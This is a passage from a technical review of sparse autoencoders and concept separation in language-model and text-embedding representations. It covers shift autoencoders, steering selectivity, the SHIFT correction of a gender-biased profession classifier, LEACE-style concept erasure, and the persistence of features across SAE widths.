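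The main experiment correlated science with positive sentiment by using more training sentences that combined the two. Each method was trained at several correlations between 0 and 1. The concepts stayed independent in the test sentences, so a latent that had merged science with positive sentiment would respond to the wrong ones.

They passed the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the resulting embeddings. These included ReLU and TopK SAEs and SpADE, which activates latents according to their distance from the embedding. For comparison, they used linear probes trained with labels, public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and a newer design that learns from pairs of texts.

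### Training on differences

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which reconstructs the difference between two embeddings. Under the additive model, everything the two texts share cancels out of this difference. One example pairs a pretty pink round matte frame with an ugly grey round metallic one. Each description contains five concepts, but only three change.

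The encoder turns the difference into a list of changes, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions. There is no activation function, so changes can be positive or negative. Limiting the list's average L1 norm favors explanations with few changes. The method does not require labels for which concepts changed.

Joshi and colleagues proved that an ideal version, which limits the number of changes directly, gives every varying concept its own latent. The theorem requires the additive model to hold and the directions of the varying concepts to be linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than dimensions. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, and for every varying concept, each of the others must change in at least one pair where that concept stays the same. This last condition allows strong correlations, and even pairs in which all but one of the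 concepts change, but it rules out two concepts that always change together.

Pairing removes shared content but adds no evidence for separating the concepts. In the salt-and-pepper sample, subtracting a text with neither concept from a text with both gives only the sum w₁ + w₂. Pairing each of the three texts that mention only salt with each of the 9,900 texts that mention neither gives 29,700 differences containing w₁ alone, but they all repeat the noise from the same three texts.

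Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B. Their MCC measures how well latent values correlate with concept labels. The first two rows of the table use simple word pairs, and the other rows use existing datasets.

| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts, up to two changes per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
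| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Correlation hurt the ordinary SAEs badly and the probe somewhat, but not the SSAE. However, each pair in the correlated dataset changes only one concept, so the pairing itself isolates the two directions. The SSAE's advantage is less clear on biographies, where its score varied by about 0.21 in either direction and a JumpReLU SAE reached 0.78. Joshi and colleagues do not claim that SSAEs are always better.

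The SSAE's directions also transferred to new words. Joshi and colleagues used words for occupations to learn a direction that changes English into French. It still worked well on words for household objects, while directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

### Recovery as the correlation rises

Mueller and colleagues trained SSAEs on randomly paired sentences. When the four concepts are independent, two sentences differ in about 2.4 of them on average, so these pairs are less convenient than those in the correlated word dataset.

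To score a method, they found the latent whose activity correlated best with each concept value in training, then measured that correlation again on the test sentences. Their MCC averages the results over the four concepts. Unlike the MCC for SynthSAEBench, it lets one latent count for two concepts.

Probes and SpADE were stable up to a correlation of about 0.5 and deteriorated beyond it. Probes still had the highest MCC by a wide margin until the correlation reached 0.9, where their MCC dropped sharply. SSAEs and TopK SAEs were the best of the methods without labels, although TopK was weaker on positive sentiment. The SSAEs' MCC stayed roughly constant up to a correlation of 1.0.

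This last result seems to conflict with the fact that perfectly co-occurring features are not identifiable, but the sampling procedure may explain the apparent conflict. Mueller and colleagues write that sentences outside science kept a uniform mix of sentiments. If so, every science sentence was positive at the highest setting, but so were some sentences about other subjects. The two concepts were then nested, with an actual correlation of about 0.58, and each could still change without the other, which satisfies the SSAE theorem's condition on pairs.

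A stable MCC is also weak evidence of separation. About a quarter of the test sentences are scientific and a third are positive. A single latent that merged these two concepts and responded equally to both would correlate at 0.68 with science and 0.74 with positive sentiment. The MCC could count this latent for both concepts, and it also averages in voice and tense, which the merger might not affect.

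A second experiment made the past tense correlate with the passive voice, with similar results. Probes again did best until the correlation reached about 0.9, and TopK SAEs and SSAEs were the best of the SAEs trained on the generated sentences. The public SAEs were much better than these at finding the past tense, especially on Gemma-2-2B, whereas on the original pair of concepts they had done about as well as the best of them. A large and varied collection of ordinary text can therefore replace text written around the concepts of interest.

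### One concept, many latents

The MCC was far from perfect even without correlation. To find out why, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers on the latents and recorded how much each latent contributed to predicting each concept. A latent scores high on disentanglement if it helps predict only one concept, and a concept scores high on completeness if it depends on only one latent.

In all the SAEs, most latents were specific to one concept (high disentanglement), but the information about each concept was spread over many latents (low completeness). Classifiers generally improved little beyond about ten latents, though those using ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50.

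The ReLU SAEs may not be a fair example of the design. About half of their latents were active on a typical input, so the sparsity penalty was probably too weak. The TopK SAEs used 128 latents per input, but on Gemma-2-2B they explained only about 78% of the variance, compared with nearly 99% for the ReLU SAEs.

### Steering one concept at a time

High disentanglement suggests that changing a latent should change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering. For each concept value, they set the latent that correlated best with it to five times that latent's highest value in the training data. They added back the part of the embedding that the SAE did not reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the result. They then used a probe at the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept.

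They defined a latent's selectivity as its effect on the intended concept value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts. On average, eight of the 11 concept values belong to other concepts, so a latent that moved all the values equally would score about 0.13. The average scores were as follows.

| Method | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
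|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. Even the best average, 0.84, corresponds to side effects of about 15% on each of eight unrelated values. Some individual latents did much better; the most selective SSAE latent for Pythia scored 1.29.

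Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced selectivity for TopK on Pythia but increased it or barely changed it in the other five comparisons. Correlation in the SAE's training data therefore can't be the main cause of these side effects.

Correlation still seemed to affect some of the generated text. When Gemma continued the phrase "Once upon a time" with the science latent raised, it wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease. When the latent came from an SAE trained at the highest correlation, the girl was also brave. Mueller and colleagues report that latents from such SAEs tended to change the output in several ways at once, though this is based on examples rather than measurements.

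### Why a good detector can be a poor control

An SAE detects a concept with its encoder, but steering uses its decoder. Suppose that in a two-dimensional embedding, science has the direction (1, 0) and positive sentiment has the direction (0, 1). A latent with the encoder direction (1, 0) responds only to science. If its decoder direction is (1, 0.5), raising the latent by 2 still adds 1 to positive sentiment. Testing when the latent fires would not reveal this side effect. Absorption caused the same kind of mismatch in the latent for "short".

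Even with a correct column, the later layers of the model can turn a change in one concept into changes in several others. A model that has learned that scientific texts are rarely about dragons should predict less fantasy when an intervention makes a text more scientific. Some of the measured side effects may therefore come from what the model has learned about language rather than from an error in the SAE.

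The latents that detect a concept in the input may also differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the two groups. They therefore repeated the test with latents chosen for their estimated effect on the final probe. This produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity, so choosing different latents did not solve the problem.

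They also steered two latents at once to see whether the latents interfered with each other. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE. They concluded that the latents act on separate subspaces and that interactions do not explain the poor selectivity.

The conclusion about interactions is sound, but additive effects do not establish separate subspaces. If the path from the intervention to the probe is linear, the effects of any two directions add up, even if the directions are nearly parallel. Two latents can therefore be perfectly additive while each raises both science and positive sentiment. For SSAEs, the test guarantees additivity because both the intervention and the linear probe are at the final layer. For the other SAEs, the result shows that the model's later layers respond almost linearly to these changes.

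Joshi and colleagues found a related mismatch between detection and steering. When an SSAE had more latents than there were varying concepts, its MCC fell substantially but its steering improved.

### Professors, nurses and gender

The generated sentences at the highest correlation probably still separated the two concepts in one direction. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, in which the training labels contain no information that separates the concepts. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled by profession and gender, and trained a linear classifier on embeddings from Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman.

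The classifier could therefore learn gender instead of profession without making any additional training errors. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that used only profession would agree with the gender labels 50% of the time.

The method, called SHIFT, corrects the classifier in four steps.

1. Estimate how much each SAE latent affects the classifier's predictions on the training biographies, and keep those with a large effect. There were 67 of them.
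2. Look at text that activates each latent and at the words the latent makes more likely, then decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 latents irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biographies with those latents still at zero.

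Marks and colleagues reported these results in 2024. The last column gives the accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
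| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The missing information came from the SAEs' training data and from the researchers. The SAEs had learned their latents from general text, where women have many professions and many nurses are men, so the dictionary could contain separate latents for gender and nursing. The researchers then judged that gender was irrelevant.

Human judgement worked as well as labels here. In the fourth row, Marks and colleagues used labels to choose the 55 latents that most affected the classifier's ability to predict gender in the balanced set, then removed them. Profession accuracy was the same as after SHIFT, and worst-group accuracy was lower. Choosing by human judgement failed with neurons because the researchers could not interpret them. Even when they used labels to choose 55 neurons, profession accuracy was only 75.5%.

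SHIFT depends on how well the SAE has separated the concepts. If an SAE has one latent for female nurses, a person must either keep the gender information or discard some of the evidence for nursing. Sorting latents is also fairly easy in this example, since gender and these two professions have recognizable vocabularies. It would be harder for two closely related technical topics.

Later work improved the procedure. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAEs with SAEs specialized for a particular subject, which raised profession accuracy by 1.7%. These are also abbreviated SSAE but are unrelated to the shift autoencoder. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on three language models, using a method called CircuitLasso to find the relevant latents. Profession accuracy was about the same as with SHIFT or slightly better,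 and agreement with gender stayed near 50%. CircuitLasso needed fewer latents and much less computing time, particularly on large models.

Joshi and colleagues used the biographies to test steering. They chose the SSAE latent that correlated best with gender and added its direction while Gemma continued prompts such as the start of an announcement by a technology company's CEO. The continuations switched to mostly female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with a Gemma Scope latent. They did not measure whether professions or other details also changed, so the test shows that the latent can control gender but not that it separates gender from other concepts.

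### From a repair to a test

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs, now known as spurious correlation removal. An SAE that separates gender from profession should allow a large correction with few latents. A language model can judge, in place of a human, which latents are irrelevant. Alternatively, a probe trained to detect gender can identify the latents that contribute most to its predictions.

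*SAEBench* (2025) uses only the probe, which avoids the cost and possible bias of a language-model judge. Human and automated checks found that the selected latents were interpretable and matched the intended concepts. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the correction achieves:

score = (A_corrected − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

Here A_biased is the original classifier's accuracy, A_corrected is its accuracy after the latents are removed, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. By this formula, SHIFT's original result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

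A gender probe trained on the biased biographies would also detect profession, so the automatic version of the test needs other examples, such as male nurses. It therefore tests whether an SAE has separate latents for two concepts when labels are available to find them, not whether anyone could find them without such labels. The checks on artificial features also cast doubt on its scores as a measure of SAE quality.

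### Erasing one of two correlated concepts

If labels for gender are available, a simpler option is to remove gender from the embeddings without an SAE. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of that name which learns an erasure from labelled embeddings and can then apply it to unlabelled ones. Let δ be the mean embedding of texts with the concept minus the mean of texts without it. With μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, the erased embedding is

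h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

After this step, the two groups have the same mean. No linear classifier trained on the erased embeddings can then predict the concept better than a constant guess, at least on the data used to fit the erasure. LEACE makes the smallest linear change to the embeddings, in squared distance, that achieves this. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a concept away is a special case of LEACE when the embeddings have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix.

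The difference δ can also contain other concepts, just as the steering direction for rain contained some thunder. Suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a collection of biographies are nurses, and that "nurse" and "female" have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mean difference between women and men is then (0.6, 1). After LEACE removes it, only the value of nurse − 0.6 × female remains.

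| Person | Nurse readout before | After erasing gender | After erasing gender within each profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Female professor | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Men and women now have the same average of 0.2, as LEACE requires. But the gap between a female nurse and a male professor has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, while the gap between a male nurse and a female professor has grown to 1.6. Most people in this collection are female nurses or male professors, so erasing gender has made the common cases harder to tell apart. Anyone who knows a person's profession can also still infer their gender, because women score 0.6 lower than men in both professions.

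In Marks and colleagues' training data, gender and profession coincide completely. The mean difference is therefore (1, 1), and female nurses get the same readout as male professors. LEACE fitted to those biographies would leave any linear classifier trained on them unable to detect either profession or gender. SHIFT avoids this because its latents are learned from other text.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is general for two associated yes-or-no labels. An erasure cannot remove gender linearly both from the whole collection and from within each profession while keeping a linear signal for profession. The covariance between an embedding and gender is the sum of a within-profession part and a between-profession part. If the professions still have different mean embeddings and are associated with gender, the between-profession part is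 not zero. LEACE makes the total zero, so the within-profession part must cancel the between-profession part.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, erases the mean difference between men and women within each profession, as in the last column of the table. It keeps the association between gender and profession, so gender can still be guessed from profession. Fitting it requires examples of all four combinations of gender and profession, which the training biographies for SHIFT lack.

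He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The intended task was to detect a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5.

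| Test | Original embeddings | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Erasing the tube with LEACE made the linear probe for pneumothorax much worse. About 73% of the loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one, as the biography example would suggest. Treated cases, which had been easier to detect than untreated ones, became harder. A nonlinear probe recovered most of the lost information, so the embedding still contained much of it.

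TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss and protected the tube information almost as well as LEACE against someone who already knows the diagnosis. Neither method protected it well, because nonlinear classifiers could still find it. The estimate for healthy lungs also depended on few examples, since only about 100 of the images without a pneumothorax that He and colleagues used to fit each erasure showed a tube.

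LEACE lowers a linear probe's performance more when the two concepts are more strongly associated. He et al. measured this effect for 85 pairs of labels on photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. For the most strongly associated third of the pairs, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on comparisons between groups with and without the erased attribute. TC-LEACE reduced that drop by about two thirds. It had no clear advantage for weakly associated pairs, and its average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

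A variant that uses the true label of every embedding can make the concept it is meant to remove easier to detect. It subtracts the group's mean difference from each embedding, which in the biography example shifts every woman's embedding by exactly (−0.6, −1). The second component removes the gender direction, but the first adds information about gender to the profession direction. On the chest X-rays, a nonlinear classifier that knew the diagnosis detected the tube better after this kind of correction, with an AUROC 0.07 to 0.14 higher than on the original embeddings.

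## Text-embedding models: separating the topics of whole documents

A language model produces an embedding for every token, so a 200-word abstract gives a sparse autoencoder a few hundred vectors to learn from. Text-embedding models, which search engines use to compare documents, produce a single vector for the whole abstract. That vector has to represent all of the abstract's topics, which are usually related. An abstract about planets around other stars, for example, will probably also mention telescopes, stellar brightness and orbits.

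Documents are also scarcer than tokens. The SAEs in the hedging experiments trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, while a large scientific field may have only a few hundred thousand papers. In a collection of 272,000 abstracts, a topic that occurs in one in 10,000 abstracts appears in about 27 of them, and perhaps only a few of those lack the topics it usually occurs with.

### Families of topics in scientific abstracts

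In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained separate TopK SAEs on 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, using 1,536-dimensional embeddings from an OpenAI model. The three SAEs they studied most closely had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with 16, 32 and 64 active per abstract, respectively. Training went through the astrophysics abstracts about 50 times, which added no new combinations of topics.

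GPT-4o labelled the latents, and a smaller model tested the labels by using them to predict each latent's activity on other abstracts. The median correlation between the smaller model's confidence and the latents' actual activity was 0.85–0.98 for astronomy and 0.65–0.71 for machine learning.

O'Neill and colleagues noticed that many latents formed groups, each with one general latent and several specific ones. They call these groups feature families and find them from co-activation, using only latents whose labels predict their activations well.

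1. For each pair of latents, count the abstracts on which both are active, and divide by the number on which one of them is active. Ignore pairs that score below 0.1.
2. Connect the latents in a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that do not form a loop.
3. Point each link from the more frequently active latent to the rarer one.
4. Start at a latent that no link points to, the parent, and follow the links. All the latents along the way belong to its family.
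5. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in total, to find smaller families. Discard families that largely duplicate others.

A typical family had five to seven latents, including the parent. In astronomy, the specific latents were active with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, as nested features should be. In machine learning, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. At the low end of that range, a family looks more like a cluster of related topics than a hierarchy.

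This method cannot find every nested pair. If absorption stops a general latent from firing whenever a specific one does, the two are never active together, so the method does not link them. The families therefore show where nesting has survived in an SAE, but they are little help in estimating how often it was lost.

Some latents also recurred across the three sizes. One for O-type stars, which are very hot, had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with its counterpart in every other SAE. When 16 latents were active per abstract, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 latents in the smallest SAE had counterparts in both larger ones with similarities above 0.95, though this number fell sharply when more latents were active. Splitting did not remove a general latent for periodic signals, which was present at all three sizes even as the larger SAEs added specific ones, such as a latent for nearly periodic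 changes in the brightness of blazars.

### Steering a search

Editing SAE latents can also steer a search query. O'Neill and colleagues tried this on 50 queries in each field, setting one of each query's active latents to zero and switching on an unrelated one. A language model compared the ten papers returned before and after the change, then chose from five options which topic had gained or lost weight.

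For comparison, another language model made the same change by rewriting the query's text. When the new query's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the judge identified the changed topic about 20% more often for the SAE edits than for the rewritten queries. Changing a whole family at once worked better than rewriting only when the aim was to give a topic less weight.

The test shows that these edits have the intended effect, but it is a weak test of separation. The latent O'Neill and colleagues switched on had no overlap with those active on the query, and the judge did not measure changes in related topics. They also observed that strong edits often activated correlated latents. They tried adjusting all the latent values together until the edited embedding, when encoded again, gave the desired values. This reduced the error when they switched a latent on but not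 when they switched one off.

### Ninety million texts

Peng and colleagues used a much larger collection to test their recovery theorems, which predict that wider SAEs keep the most prevalent features and add rarer ones. They embedded about 90 million texts with two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). The texts were questions, answers and passages from 13 datasets, including 27.6 million multilingual passages. For each model, they trained nine TopK SAEs, doubling the width each time from 512 to 131,072 latents. They set k, the number of active latents, to 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for widths from 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two widest SAEs.

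If the theory is right, the latents of a small SAE should reappear in all the larger ones. Peng and colleagues matched the dictionary columns of two SAEs one to one, allowing only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a direction persistent if it has a match in every larger SAE. The last column of the table compares two SAEs of the same width with different random starting points.

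| Width | Larger SAEs to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched between two Gemini runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the directions at width 4,096 were therefore still present after a 32-fold increase in width. When Peng and colleagues instead compared latents by the correlation of their activations, the share was 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

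Directions that two SAE runs agree on may not persist in wider SAEs. At width 512, the narrowest tested, two runs agreed on 92% of their directions, but only 59% persisted. Many of the directions they agreed on were probably mixtures that any SAE of that size would learn. At width 32,768, variation between runs seems to limit persistence instead. Two runs agreed on only 54.5% of directions, which is close to the 48.5% that persisted.

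Latents that were active on more texts were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In SAEs with widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was active on more texts than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

### Training on different texts

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues divided 12 of the datasets into those built from Wikipedia and those not, and separately into two random groups. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each of the four collections, then compared the four SAEs with one another and with an SAE trained on everything.

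Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions had matches across collections, compared with at most 15%, and typically 1%, of principal components. Some of the collections shared datasets, which probably explains the higher SAE figures.

Principal components are an easy baseline to beat because, when two components explain nearly the same amount of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely within their plane. The comparison still shows that having similar data does not guarantee similar directions. Latents that were common in both collections were again much more likely to have a match in the other.

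### General features that vanish and return

To test nested features, Peng and colleagues used three labelled collections:

- 200,000 common English words, which they grouped by first letter and by first two letters
- 69,182 cities, grouped by country and continent
- the names of 123,495 species, grouped at six levels from kingdom to genus

For each category, they chose the single latent and threshold that best detected it on half of the items, then computed F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest at an SAE width of 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of all three hierarchies. Wide SAEs therefore detected specific categories without losing the general ones.

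Recovery of some general features got worse before it improved. The clearest example in the Gemini SAEs is the feature for words beginning with "a". The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the latent.

| Width | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | General "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | General "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
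| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | General "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

At width 2,048, the SAE had a separate latent for each of the prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent missed most words beginning with them. At width 131,072, the SAE had both a general latent and specific ones, so the general feature had not split permanently.

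The dictionary columns help explain the gap. Peng and colleagues approximated the columns of the smaller SAEs as weighted sums of columns from the widest. At width 2,048, the "ab" column was roughly 0.85 times the widest SAE's "ab" column plus 0.36 times its "a" column. The specific latent included part of the general direction, just as the latent for "short" included the direction for words starting with S.

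Peng and colleagues also looked for hierarchies without using labels. They searched the widest Gemini SAE for pairs of latents, one general and one specific. The general latent had to be active on most texts that activate the specific one, and the specific latent on at most half of the texts that activate the general one. They found 114,762 such pairs, some of which form chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns and music to jazz to John Coltrane.

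### One latent for everything called "transform"

Peng and colleagues use "molecule" for a latent whose direction combines several features, and "atoms" for the features. Their most detailed example, from the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, is a latent that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the robots in the Transformers films.

To take it apart, they used orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit that recalculates all the weights after each new column. They rebuilt the latent's column from the 131,072 columns of the widest SAE, stopping when the squared error fell below 0.05. This took 17 columns, of which these had the largest positive weights:

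| Latent in the widest SAE | Weight |
|---|---|
| The word "transform" and its variants | 0.68 |
| The Transformers franchise | 0.20 |
| Change in general | 0.17 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.16 |
| Geometric and matrix transformations | 0.06 |

The result had a cosine of 0.975 with the original column, so it accounted for about 95% of the column's squared length. For a random direction and random columns, 17 steps would account for about 13%.

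The separation is clearer in individual texts than in the weights. The question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?" activated the merged latent. In the widest SAE, the same question activated the franchise latent at 0.24 and the electrical latent at 0.03, and did not activate the other three. A definition of an electrical transformer activated the electrical latent at 0.30 and the word latent at 0.17.

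These meanings share a word but are largely unrelated, and few documents would cover both robots and voltage. The latent for "transform" fires alongside several of the specific senses, so a narrow SAE can use fewer latents by combining those senses. A latent that seems to respond to unrelated subjects may therefore be a set of features that each co-occur with the same general feature.

Many texts that activated the "change" latent, such as a question about changing a software subscription, did not activate the merged latent, even though its column contained some of the "change" direction.

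The example is limited because Peng and colleagues selected the texts by hand and the widest SAE's latents are proxies for the true features. Some of these latents may be mixtures that an even wider SAE would separate.

The same SAE had twelve latents for the months. Peng and colleagues ran PCA on these latents' activations for all 366 dates of the year and found a circle like the one in the raw embeddings. The circle came entirely from which latents were active together and how strongly, because the calculation did not use the latents' directions. This is further evidence that separate month features can produce a circle.

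### Width or sparsity

The return of the letter "a" seems to support the idea that splitting is a temporary stage. However, as the width grew from 2,048 to 131,072, the number of latents the SAEs could use per text also grew, from 32 to 128.

Peng and colleagues show why this matters with a small example. Suppose half of a set of texts mention a pet cat and the other half mention a pet dog. Suppose also that the features "pet", "cat" and "dog" have perpendicular directions, and that each feature has value 1 when present.

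| Latents available | Best columns | Squared error | Active per text | Is one latent active on all the texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mixture of 2 parts pet, 1 part cat and 1 part dog | ½ | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Pet + cat, pet + dog | 0 | 1 | No |
| 3 | Pet, cat, dog | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The single latent is an example of hedging, and it leaves half the error that a pure "pet" latent would. With two latents, "pet" is present only as part of the two columns. Three latents can separate all the features, but only if the SAE may use two at once. If k were 1, adding more latents would never recover "pet" as a separate latent.

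Even with k = 2, the last two dictionaries have the same error when every feature has value 1, so TopK training does not favor the separate features. If the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, the errors differ, because the cat texts then spread over a plane that a single column cannot cover.

Peng and colleagues tested the role of sparsity by training new SAEs with k = 128 at widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 and comparing them with the two widest. The dip in the recovery of "a" disappeared. They conclude that too small a k may be the main cause of feature splitting. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an L0 below the true number of active features mixes latents.

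The control is good evidence that splitting isn't permanent. It also means that the general feature may have returned in the original result because the wide SAEs could use more latents, rather than because they were wide. The new runs didn't include a width of 2,048, where the table shows the split, so they don't show how large k would have to be at that width.

When Peng and colleagues replaced the small SAEs with the versions that had a larger k of 128, fewer of their directions persisted in the original larger SAEs. At width 4,096, the share fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. A larger k can therefore preserve a general feature in a narrow SAE but make the SAE's dictionary as a whole less stable.

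The columns for words beginning with "a" also became more distinct, with their median cosine falling from 0.14 at width 32,768 and k = 64 to 0.01 at width 131,072 and k = 128. Width and k changed together here too. Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They think the columns for these latents share a San Francisco component that a looser sparsity setting would separate out, but they did not test this on Anthropic's model.

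All three labelled collections consist of single words or short names, some of them inside a brief question. An SAE with k = 128 can use as many latents for the word "abbey" as for a paragraph on medieval architecture, so it can easily use both a general latent and a specific one for the word. In a document that covers several topics, each topic gets a smaller share of the latents. Even with these short texts, no SAE reliably detected a city's continent until the text included the question of which continent the city was in. The evidence that SAEs recover nested features is therefore strongest for the simplest texts.

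### What persistence leaves open

A dictionary of random directions would fail the persistence test. In 3,072 dimensions, the closest of 131,072 random directions to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, far below the threshold of 0.7. The persistent directions must therefore reflect something in the embeddings, but each need not match a single feature.

Some mixtures pass the threshold. For example, the merged latent for thunder and rain has a cosine of 0.707 with each feature, so it would still count as matched if a larger SAE separated the two.

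A latent's direction can also persist while its behaviour changes. The general "a" column at width 2,048 was about 0.92 times its counterpart in the widest SAE plus small amounts of other columns, but the latent missed most of the words it should have detected. Correlated activations are better evidence in such cases. In simulations with known features, Peng and colleagues found that setting k far below the true number of active features reduced the persistence of activations in particular.

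Persistence, like agreement between training runs, cannot reveal that two features have been merged if they always occur together. The labelled collections provide an independent check, but only for categories already named.

Latents can also point in nearly the same direction but have labels with little connection in meaning. O'Neill and colleagues found ten such pairs, each with one latent from each field and a cosine above 0.95. One pair was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". The latents in these pairs also had very similar activations, so they may respond to something the labels miss, such as the wording.

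Most latents in the widest SAE remain untested because there was no larger SAE to compare them with. Comparing the two embedding models provides a partial test. At width 131,072, about 11,000 Gemini latents (8%) had a Nemotron counterpart whose activations correlated with theirs at 0.7 or higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000.

### Search indexes and satellite images

Search performance is a practical test of how much information the latents keep. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on embeddings of 8.8 million passages and about half a million queries from SimLM, a retrieval model, then repeated the searches with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the embeddings. The main score is the average across queries of 1 divided by the correct passage's rank, or zero if that passage is not in the top ten. The original embeddings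 scored 0.411, reconstructions with 32 latents scored 0.328, and those with 128 scored 0.371.

A looser sparsity setting may bring back general features, but it made individual latents less coherent in a test by Park and colleagues. They gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a latent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model succeeded 86% of the time with 32 active latents and 76% with 128. The test can miss latents that mix related topics, because a passage about gardening would stand out from nine about transformers even if those nine covered different kinds of transformers.

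Park and colleagues also built a search index that uses latents in place of words. With up to 65 latents per passage, the index scored 0.368. BM25, a standard keyword method, scored 0.183, and SPLADE v2, which expands texts with related words, scored 0.340. SPLADE v2 did better on one of the two smaller test sets. On 988 queries for which BM25 did not rank the correct passage in its top 1,000, the latent index scored 0.143 and the original embeddings scored 0.185.

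One of those queries was about when the fall starts. Keyword search returned a passage about falling objects. The latent index found the right passage, even though one of the matching latents was labeled "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", which seems very similar to the merged "transform" latent. Other matching latents, for October weather and for solstices and equinoxes, indicated that "fall" meant the season. A search can therefore work well with latents that are not fully separated if several of them contribute.

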